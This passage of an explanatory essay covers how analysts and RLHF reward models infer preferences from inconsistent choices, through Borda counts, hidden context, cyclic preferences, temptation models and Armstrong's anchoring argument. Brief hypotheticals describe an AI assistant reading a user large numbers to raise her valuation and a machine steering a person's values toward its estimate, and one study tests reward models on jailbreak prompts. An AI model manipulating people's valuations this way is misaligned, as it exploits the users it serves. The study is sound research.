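A comes out 1 point above B and C, which tie. She preferred B to C by 2 points when she compared them directly, but she also put C 1 point above A and A 3 points above B, which indirectly puts C 4 points above B. The method gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one, so the difference between B and C is (2 × 2 − 4) / 3 = 0.

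An analyst who discards the inconsistency as noise would instead make the smallest change that makes her choices consistent, which is to reverse her weakest preference, the one for C over A. This gives the ranking A, B, C. Both methods pick A, but they differ on which one she should take if another tenant gets A first.

The scores leave something over:

| Comparison | Her margin | Margin from the scores | Remainder |
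|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each flat beats the next by the same amount. It favours no flat, so it has no effect on the ranking. Jiang and colleagues prove that any set of margins splits in exactly one way into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part. They use the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. By this measure her ranking is unreliable, because the squares of her margins add up to 14, of which the scores account for 2 and the cycle for 12.

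Reporting only the scores assumes that the remainder contains nothing the chooser wants. That is reasonable if she was careless, but not if she was weighing several criteria, a possibility that Jiang and colleagues also raise. The remainder measures how circular her preferences are and can show where the circularity lies, but not why it arises. In one of their examples, diners disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them put the second group above the first. A ranking of all six foods is then unreliable within each group but reliable in placing the second group above the first.

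Averaging is also more practical, because a computer can find least-squares scores quickly even for thousands of options, whereas finding the smallest set of judgements to reverse soon becomes intractable as the number of options grows. Neither method is neutral, though. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023) used seven criteria to compare two procedures for making inconsistent preferences consistent, and concluded that two of the criteria are incompatible.

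### What a reward model averages over

Developers who use RLHF average in this way, usually without saying so. They collect comparisons from many raters on many days and fit one score to each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that if raters split 70/30 over two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can only record this as a small gap between the scores. A small gap could mean that everybody finds the responses about equally good, or that people hold strong and opposite views.

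Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, the quality the rater was told to judge, or random error in the rater's judgement. They prove that when there is hidden context, the scores fitted by standard preference learning rank the options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the alternatives.

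Suppose people compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited. The model fits best when each option's predicted wins equal its wins in the data. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

An example with a single person is a commuter who can cycle, take the bus or walk. On the 60% of days that are dry, the three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. On the other 40% it rains, and they are worth 1, 10 and 0. She always picks the better of any two options on the day, but the analyst doesn't know the weather.

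| Option | Dry days | Wet days | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2 | 1 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Bus | 1 | 10 | 70% | 4.6 |
| Walking | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

She chooses cycling over the bus 60% of the time and over walking every time, so cycling wins 80% of its comparisons on average. The bus wins 70%, because she chooses it over cycling 40% of the time and over walking every time. A reward model trained on her choices would therefore rank cycling first, although the bus is worth almost three times as much to her on average. The model learns that she prefers the bus on wet days, but not how much she minds the rain.

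No other method could recover this from the same data. If the bus were worth only 2 on wet days, she would make the same choices, but cycling would have the higher average (1.6 against 1.4). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm seeing only comparisons with hidden context can't always recover the order of the average utilities, even with unlimited data.

Errors would help a little, because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. If the commuter followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she would almost never cycle on a wet day and would quite often take the bus on a dry one. She would choose the bus over cycling 56% of the time overall, and the Borda count would favour the bus too. But such errors don't make the method work in general. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume them and still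 find that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the Borda order matches the order of the averages if each option's value varies around its own average independently of the others and with the same distribution, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Small random changes of mood might meet these conditions. Weather doesn't, because it changes the value of the bus by 9 points and the value of cycling by 1.

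The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people compare. Suppose the commuter can also take a taxi, worth 0.5 to her on dry days and 5 on wet days. The bus beats the taxi every time, but cycling beats it only on dry days. Cycling now has a Borda count of 73% and the bus has 80%, so their order reverses, although the value of each to her is the same as before. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response in the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

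The same arithmetic applies when the hidden context is a person's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but hurts poor students a great deal. A chatbot that maximised average utility would have kept the information. But the researchers also warn that averaging favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

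### One person who wavers and two groups who disagree

The pooled data look the same for the commuter as for an office in which 60% of the staff always prefer cycling and 40% always prefer the bus, because cycling is chosen over the bus 60% of the time in both cases. The difference matters to an employer, because the office needs bike racks for some people and bus passes for others, while the commuter needs a way to travel in the rain.

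Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define three quantities to show what such data leave open. They score one option as +1 and the other as −1. The first quantity, μ (mu), is the average score across all answers, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second, τ (tau), measures persistent disagreement as the variance between people's long-run averages. The third, α (alpha), is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. When it doesn't, they assume that people with no preference choose either option with equal probability.

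Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The other two can take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 60/40 split, τ can lie anywhere from 0, where everyone wavers in the same way, to 0.96, where everyone has a fixed preference. α can be as high as 0.8, in which case four in five answers would be coin tosses by people who don't care, and the rest would all favour cycling.

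Asking the same person twice helps identify the cause of the split. Two randomly chosen members of staff disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), whatever the cause. One person asked twice also gives conflicting answers 48% of the time if all staff waver alike, but never does if they all have fixed preferences. In general, the rate of disagreement between two people exceeds the rate within one person by τ/2. Repeated questions therefore reveal τ and a "no preference" button reveals α, but a full account of the split requires both.

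The proof doesn't require groups of people, so an analyst can also apply it to the settings in which one person chooses. The woman who ordered soup in 95% of her morning orders and 32.5% of her counter orders chose it 70% of the time overall. Two of her orders picked at random conflict 42% of the time, but two from the same setting conflict only 23% of the time. This gap gives a τ of 0.375, out of a possible 0.84 for someone with her overall rate, so nearly half of her inconsistency is associated with the setting.

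The method assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, apart from their shared source. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to appear consistent will look as if she has a firm preference. The method may also need a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of question, where the right response was to treat disagreement as noise, to personalise, or to ask for more information. With 512 anonymous answers per question, a computer did little better than guess which kind it was. Adding at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option made it reliable. But their general guarantee of a 95% chance of the right decision would require about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers for one such question. They tested the method only on data generated from their own model.

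Another option is to ask for longer rankings. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of rater in a population requires rankings of at least three options, not just pairwise comparisons. For example, if half the raters rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if the raters are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, since B is always in the middle in the first. But anonymous rankings still don't show whether the two orders come from two groups of people or from one group in two moods.

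### Reward models that estimate a spread

Some researchers keep the pooled data but change the model so that it estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a collection in which raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The model wasn't told which half a comparison came from. They measured how much of the variation in value the responses themselves explained, as opposed to hidden context. With a bell curve for each response, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data indicated that the model was missing some context. The exact figures are less informative because they depend on how the model represents the range of values. A version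 that used a set of fixed values for each response instead of a bell curve gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data.

The spread can be useful even when its source is unknown. The researchers tested their models on pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of cases. A model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated range did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

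In the bell-curve version, as in Thurstone's model, comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the averages and spreads. Fang and colleagues address this by adding two labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. The two bars provide two equations for two unknowns, the response's average and its standard deviation. If the bars are set at 0 and 2, a response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

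Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with divided ratings. But their bar labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, with one score per response. The spread may therefore partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that estimates a probability for each possible rating of a response, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The model's distributions can have two peaks, which might represent two camps of raters. But the four benchmarks behind those gains test whether the model picks the better response, so they provide no evidence that the peaks match real camps.

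None of these models has data on who made which choice. A wide spread can come from people disagreeing with each other, wavering or making mistakes. Separating these causes still takes something like repeated questions.

### Weighing a person's own values

So far, a value's weight has depended on how often a person's choices follow it, which can go badly wrong. The regretful smoker, for example, smokes many times a day but may say only once a year that she wants to stop. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a different kind of average in his 2018 essay *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. A machine would combine one person's conflicting values into a single reward function, with weights that reflect how strongly she holds each value and what she thinks of her own values.

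Armstrong's main example is someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The machine estimates a weight for each value from all the available signs: she sometimes gives in, she feels sad when she gains weight, and she takes steps in advance to keep herself from eating bacon. It then multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results. Armstrong acknowledges that treating her behavior and feelings as signs of what she values already requires normative assumptions.

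A person's opinions about her own values, which Armstrong calls meta-values, change the weights of those values. Suppose she gives bacon a weight of 0.6 and slimness 0.4, and also believes, with a weight of 0.3, that she shouldn't worry about her figure. The weight of slimness then falls to 0.1. If she held that opinion with a weight of 0.5, slimness would fall to 0 rather than −0.1, because rejecting the wish to be slim doesn't mean wanting to be fat. Meta-values can also refer to each other in circles. To handle this, Armstrong puts the values in some order, adjusts each one using only those before it, and averages the results over all possible orders.

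People often haven't formed a view yet, and the one they form may depend on how someone puts the question. Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if she first hears that lazy people use it to cheat, and accept it if she first hears that efficient people use it to save effort. He proposes averaging the weight she would give it over the futures in which she considers it without undue influence. Most of the difficulty lies in defining "undue influence", which he says remains an open problem.

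Armstrong asks only that the result be adequate, meaning that it isn't disastrous by the person's present values and that any strong value has a strong effect unless her other values oppose it. A Borda count can't guarantee even this, because it gives a strong value no more influence than a weak one.

### Compromises that she never wants

The average of a person's choices can be something she wouldn't choose on any occasion. Someone who likes her tea either hot or iced doesn't want it lukewarm. Armstrong himself raises a version of this problem, in which a machine expects that a person will later give some value a weight of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The machine adopts 0.5, which is wrong in both futures. If the person also wants to agree with the machine about her values, the machine has a reason to steer her towards 0.5.

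The tea example yields a lukewarm compromise only because it averages the temperatures she chooses instead of how much she enjoys each one. An analyst who averages her enjoyment will find that lukewarm tea scores badly on every occasion, and will serve it hot or iced. Some bad compromises come from the Borda count rather than from averaging utilities. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for short and for long summaries and 1 for medium ones, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count. They win only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, but a system that picks the highest Borda count would still produce them.

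Averaging utilities can also select an option that is never the person's favourite. Suppose the commuter could join a car-sharing scheme, worth 1.8 to her on dry days and 9.5 on wet ones. She would do better cycling on dry days and taking the bus on wet ones, but the scheme has the highest average utility, at 4.88. If she has to commit to one form of transport for a year, the scheme seems the right choice, because it is always nearly as good as her favourite for that day. She would never pick it on a given morning, but that is a weak objection to a compromise that has to serve many occasions.

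A different rule for compromises, such as making her worst days as good as possible, depends on where zero lies on each kind of day, which her choices don't determine. Adding 5 to every wet-day value changes neither her choices nor the order of the averages, but it can change which days count as her worst and so which option the rule picks. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. But even an average needs a common unit, because it treats 10 on a wet day as five times as much as 2 on a dry one. The analyst has to get that comparison from something other than her choices.

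An analyst who doesn't trust the comparison can avoid averaging. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, model one person as having several utilities at once, such as the speed and the weight of a laptop, and keep every option that no other option beats on all of them. For the commuter, this rules out walking but keeps the bus, cycling and the car-sharing scheme. The method makes no unsupported claim about her, but she still has to choose among those three.

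There is also no case for a compromise when she can decide each morning. If she cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones, her average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, more than any single option gives her. A system would need information about the weather to choose that well for her.

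## Fitting the inconsistency, in the values or in the errors

With a record of the weather, an analyst can explain the commuter's choices completely: she cycles when it's dry and takes the bus when it rains. The weather belongs in her reward function, since rain changes what each way of travelling is worth to her, and nobody would call her bus rides mistakes. The burgers at the lunch counter could go in either of two places, and each gives a different model:

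Values: R(option, setting), with the same planner in every setting.

Errors: R(option), with a planner that changes with the setting.

### Cycles as part of what someone wants

The flat-hunter compares different pairs of flats, but the flats stay the same and no outside variable like the weather changes. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a model with one score per option can't represent a cycle, so a modeller who wants to treat her cycle as part of her values has to give up that rule.

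Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep a score r for each option and add a term c that depends on the pair:

advantage of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j).

The advantage gives the log odds of choosing i over j, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic term changes sign when i and j trade places. To compute it, the model gives each option a position. In the simplest version, the positions lie on a circle and the term is proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. If the three flats sit 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount.

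The flat-hunter's margins were 3, 2 and 1, but the scores from averaging imply margins of 1, 0 and −1. The model can reproduce her margins exactly by adding a cyclic term of 2 to each. Jiang and colleagues took that difference of 2 as a sign that her ranking was unreliable, while Huang and colleagues count it as part of her preference.

A system that accepts the cycle needs some way to choose, because every flat loses to another one. Huang and colleagues, like several groups before them, borrow a solution from game theory. Two players each propose an option, and the person picks the one she prefers. The system looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a lottery over the options, with the chances set so that no other proposal beats it more than half the time. If the flat-hunter's margins are log odds, she chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 88% and C over A 73%. The equilibrium then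 gives A a 36% chance, B 22% and C 42%. C is the most likely flat, although averaging put it joint last, because A beats B so easily that the lottery needs a lot of C, the only flat that beats A, to keep A from winning more than half the time. A lottery makes more sense for a chatbot that answers the same question many times than for someone choosing one flat to live in for years.

The evidence for the model is modest. Huang and colleagues built artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Their model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than an earlier model that had only the cyclic term. They also proved that the earlier model, with any fixed number of dimensions, can't fit an overall winner alongside every possible cycle.

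On a standard benchmark that asks for the best of four answers, the new model scored 57.6% when built on a small language model, against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best version of the earlier model. With a larger language model it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for both alternatives. Small design choices changed the scores by about as much. Removing a constraint on the positions lowered the larger model's score by 0.97 points in one version and raised it by 0.58 in another.

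The benchmark also has correct answers, so a high score on it doesn't show that people's preferences contain cycles. The theory requires the positions to be centred on zero, but in the trained model they weren't. Huang and colleagues say this suggests the cyclic term had absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. An analyst therefore can't treat the size of that term as the amount of cyclic preference in the data. A judge who makes the same mistake every time would also produce a cyclic term.

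### Temptation and false beliefs

An analyst who puts the inconsistency in the planner has to say how the person errs. Evans and colleagues do this for temptation and for false beliefs. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d steps away counts for only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so she takes the $100. From a month away, $100 in 30 days counts as 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days as 110/32 = 3.44, so she prefers to wait. Someone who discounted each extra day by the same percentage would never reverse in this way, because the one-day gap would cost the same fraction whenever it came.

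How she plans depends on what she expects her later self to do, as well as on the formula. In the model, a naive person assumes she will keep weighing things as she does today, while a sophisticated person knows her weights will shift and plans around it. Evans and colleagues show the difference with two diners, Alice and Beth, on a map with a vegetarian café and two donut shops.

Here is a version with invented numbers. One donut shop is 4 minutes away. The café is 7 minutes away along a street that passes the other donut shop after 5 minutes. A donut is worth 10 when she eats it and nothing afterwards. The café is worth 4 at the meal and 16 a minute later, when she feels better for having eaten well. With k = 1 and steps of one minute, the options at the start come to

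nearer donut shop: 10/5 = 2.00

café: 4/8 + 16/9 = 2.28.

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café. One minute from the second donut shop, and three from the café, she weighs them again:

donut: 10/2 = 5.00

café: 4/4 + 16/5 = 4.20.

She goes in for a donut. Beth has the same preferences but foresees this, so she takes an 8-minute detour that avoids the second shop. The detour is worth 4/9 + 16/10 = 2.04 to her, which is still more than the nearer donut shop is worth.

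Evans and colleagues reason in the other direction, from a person's movements to her preferences. They treat her utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or neither) as unknowns, give each a uniform prior over some range, and apply Bayes' rule. From a path like Alice's, their program infers either that she acts very randomly or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donuts, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop. But her preference can't be too strong, or she would have walked past the second donut shop. In the invented version, with k and the one-to-four split between the café's two values held fixed, the café must be worth between 17.6 and 23.8 in total, against 10 for the donut. An analyst who ignored temptation would conclude that she likes donuts, and couldn't explain why she passed up the nearer shop.

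If Beth had a false belief, different values could explain the same movements. Suppose a noodle shop near her route is closed. She may have taken the long way round to avoid donuts, or she may have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The program keeps both possibilities. Her path suggests that she likes noodles a good deal if she probably thought the shop was open, but it gives no evidence about her liking for noodles if she knew it was closed.

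Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same paths. In one experiment, 120 participants had already seen the diner go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated highest the explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 participants knew nothing about the diner and wrote their own explanations. Most of these cited a false belief or a simple preference, and fewer mentioned temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation scores lower when nothing else is known because it explains the path only for a narrow range of values, as in the calculation for Alice.

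After two donut trips and one café trip, the program inferred a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. That probability also depended on the prior, and it rose as the researchers made high noise less likely beforehand. So an analyst who is reluctant to call choices random will be more likely to attribute the same three trips to temptation.

Agreement with human judges shows that the program reasons about others roughly as people do, but not that the program or the judges are right about the diner, who was a simulation. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for further work.

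### Mistaken goals, short plans and habits

People also fail for reasons other than temptation. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes errors at three levels. A person can briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead, or carry out a good plan clumsily. How far she gets before correcting the error helps to tell these apart. Someone who turns back for her keys one step out of the house has probably just made a slip, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably failed to plan.

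In their model, the person's goal has a small chance at each step of turning into a scrambled version of itself, and a scrambled goal has the same chance of turning back. She plans by searching ahead for a limited, random number of steps. Each time she acts, she has a small, fixed chance of doing something unintended. The Boltzmann model, which they used for comparison, assumes she works out the value of every situation in advance and errs only in picking actions.

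The difference shows in a game where a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The player spelled "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". People watching guessed "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack, and so did the three-level model. The Boltzmann model gave more weight to "reap", because fewer moves lead there from "paer". In a maze game, a player used a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem and was then stuck at the second. Once the first door opened, human observers thought the red gem was the goal. The Boltzmann model shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key.

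Across all 16 recordings per game, the three-level model's guesses had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human guess in the maze game and 0.86 in the word game, the highest of any model tested. But simpler models did slightly better on some types of mistake. In the maze game, models with only action errors matched people's guesses slightly better when the player made simple missteps. In the word game, the Boltzmann model did well even on short-sighted plans, probably because the player had to undo only one or two moves. A detailed account of errors therefore helps most when a mistake has large or lasting consequences.

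All these models still treat much of the randomness as independent from one choice to the next, but many errors are habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If her goal is only to get to the office, the Boltzmann model predicts B for the fifth day as confidently as for the first, because it treats each day's error as independent.

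Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy).

Better policies are more likely, but the person has one policy and sticks to it. A simplified version has only two habits, "usually A" and "usually B", each of which she follows 90% of the time. Suppose the formula gives the worse habit, "usually A", a prior probability of 25%. The chance that she takes route A on the first day is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. If she does, the probability that "usually A" is her habit rises to 75%, and the chance that she takes route A again rises to 70%. After four days in a row on route A, that chance is almost 90%. Under a model with independent errors at the same starting rate, it would still be 30%.

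They tested their method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a program trained on many other recordings of the game, although it learned each player's habits during a single game lasting less than three minutes.

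In these tests the researchers knew the reward, because players score by delivering soup. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't infer the right reward when it isn't, and they leave the inference itself to future work. Inferring the reward would be harder than predicting behaviour. Someone who takes route A every day may have a bad habit, or she may like the trees. The repetition shows that her deviation is stable, but not whether it comes from her values or from errors in her planning.

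### Learning the planner from examples

These researchers all chose in advance which errors to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a computer could learn the errors from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into behaviour, and adjusted both the network and the rewards to match what the person did.

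This can't work without further assumptions, because any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also need one of two other assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows what the person wanted on some of the tasks, and can learn her errors there before inferring what she wanted on the rest. The second is that the person is close to rational, so the network can start out as a rational planner and change only as far as her behaviour requires. When the researchers didn't start the network as a rational planner, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, and a system that pursued them earned between −4% and 3% of the possible reward.

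The people in the experiment were simulations moving around small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They came in six types: rational, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version that chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule. For each method, Shah and colleagues measured how much of the possible reward a system would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards perfectly. Averaging their results over the six types gives:

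| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes a rational person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann person | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns errors from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learns errors starting from rationality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes a rational person | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

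Among the networks, learning the errors worked better on average than assuming them. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small next to the loss from using a network at all, since a network only approximates good planning. For the rational person without noise, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards earned 86.9%.

Their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact method did better on all six types of simulated person without noise, including the biased ones, but much worse when the person was noisy, falling to under 9% in two cases. Learning from known rewards did much better on average across all twelve simulated people. The exact method is probably the better choice if an analyst is sure that the person rarely acts at random. Otherwise, it risks a larger loss in performance than the network's approximations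 do.

The first assumption may be the weakest for real people. Shah and colleagues call it strong, because someone can have different habits for different kinds of task. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah spoke more favourably of the Boltzmann model than he and his colleagues had in their paper. He said that a model of a person mainly needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both. He still thought it would probably go wrong on systematic mistakes. If someone makes the same bad choice every time, the model implies either that the same random error kept recurring by chance or that she wanted the bad outcome.

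### What an error can reveal

Errors can help an analyst infer a person's values if the planner model describes them accurately. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when the analyst knows exactly how a person errs, that person's behaviour can reveal more about her values than a perfectly rational person's would.

Their proof uses a choice between two options. One is worth θ (theta), which may be 1, 2 or 3, and the other is worth 0. Suppose the first is a bowl of soup and the second is skipping lunch. A rational person takes the soup every time, whatever θ is, so her choices reveal nothing about how much she likes it. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ):

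| Value of the soup | Rational person takes it | Boltzmann person takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.3% |

After enough lunches, the analyst can infer the soup's value from how often she mistakenly skips it. Most of the information comes from those mistakes. If the three values are equally likely at first, seeing her take the soup once lowers the probability that it's worth only 1 from 33% to 29%, while seeing her skip it once raises that probability to 62%.

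The analyst needs to know β, because the person's choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward. The proof also assumes that the analyst knows the person's exact choice probabilities, which are hard to tell apart when the values are high. For example, a soup worth 5 and a soup worth 6 would be chosen with probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%.

Systematic errors can be informative for the same reason. Alice's choice of the donut put an upper limit on how much she likes the café, whereas a diner who didn't discount would have walked to the café whether it was worth slightly more than the donut or a hundred times more. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated drivers who wanted to merge into another lane. They gave the drivers four reward functions that differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the analyst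 learned almost nothing (an information gain of 0.004, where 1.39 would have identified the reward function with certainty). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead simply merged if speed mattered little to them, but swung off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot, so the information gain was 0.696, about half the maximum.

They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. Seven of the eight, at some strength, led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. Extreme errors usually made inference worse, as when someone chooses completely at random and so reveals nothing about what they want.

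The finding counts against discarding inconsistent choices as mistakes, because they may be the most informative ones in the record. But it depends on having the right model of the error, and a wrong one can leave the analyst worse off than if she had ignored the behaviour. The model doesn't always have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an analyst who assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. They deliberately used only simulated people, because checking an inference about a real person would have required knowing her true reward function, and learning that would have meant assuming something about her errors.

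### Why an accurate model isn't enough

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a deeper difficulty in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that an analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst must then find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Nobody will ever have such a table, so the real problem can only be harder.

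He assumes that people will want machines to make better decisions than human experts do. But he points out that judging a model by its accuracy, as is usual, leads only to a copy of human decision-making. A perfect model of the woman at the lunch counter predicts 27 burgers in 40 visits, and a machine that acts on the prediction will order 27 burgers, including any that were mistakes.

The machine can therefore improve on the person only through its model of her mistakes. That model determines what the machine should do differently and, by implication, which of her behaviour it should keep. Christiano concludes that the error model is the main part of the problem, though researchers often treat it as a detail.

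But the analyst can't use accuracy to determine which error model is right, because the three readings of the woman's lunches predicted her orders equally well.

The remaining option is to write the error model by hand. Christiano thinks this is probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, because human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. "Reproductive success" might be the best-supported answer to what the human brain is optimising, but the analyst is trying to find out what people value.

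One possible reply is that the table contains more than everyday behaviour. It also records what the woman would say about her lunches after thinking about them for a year, and a machine could act on that instead of on what she orders. This might well improve on her own choices. But whoever builds the machine has then assumed that she makes fewer mistakes after a year's thought. That assumption is itself a simple model of her mistakes, so an error model is still needed, though it is easier to write down.

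Christiano allows an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, the kind of problem the Google Maps engineers were working on. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where decisions have much wider consequences. But a narrow domain isn't enough. Choosing between soup and a burger is about as narrow as a decision can be, and a simple error model fits it only if the analyst already knows which of the diner's orders were errors.

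## Why behaviour alone cannot separate errors from values

An analyst who doesn't know which orders were errors can't find out by watching for longer. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the method of weighing a person's conflicting values, uses a well-known experiment to explain why. Psychologists asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked how much they would pay for it. Students with high digits offered more, even though the digits have nothing to do with the product. Psychologists call this anchoring.

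Armstrong's simplified version has one person and one product. A cordless keyboard is worth $25 to her, and when someone asks her for a price she names $25 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $5. If she has just heard a number s, she instead offers

¾ × $25 + ¼ × s + random error.

She offers about $41 after hearing 90 and about $21 after hearing 10. Two-digit numbers average about 50, so over many trials her average offer approaches about $31.25.

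More data quickly rule out the idea that she offers $25 plus simple noise. Each offer makes that account about six times less probable relative to the formula above, so after ten offers it has typically fallen behind by a factor of tens of millions. But two other accounts remain:

With a biased planner and a plain reward, the keyboard is always worth $25 to her, but her offer moves a quarter of the way towards any number she hears.

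In the explanation with a plain planner and an odd reward, the keyboard really is worth ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s to her once she has heard s, and she offers that amount, plus or minus a random error.

The two accounts predict the same probability for each possible offer, so no number of offers can favour one over the other. Simplicity doesn't favour either, because each contains the same formula once. Simple noise takes only one number to describe, but anchoring has a structure that any account fitting the data must include, either in the person's errors or in their values.

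The choice between the two accounts matters to anyone acting on her behalf. Suppose she has just heard the number 90 and a shop is selling the keyboard for $35. A shopping assistant built on the first account doesn't buy it, since it is worth only $25 to her. An assistant built on the second buys it, since it is now worth $41.25 to her, and might also read her large numbers to make her value it more. Almost everyone thinks the first assistant is right. *Normative assumptions* points out that hardly anybody argues that anchoring is a human value, but people can't have got that conviction from her offers.

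### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They write a person's policy as the result of applying her planner to her reward function:

π = p(R).

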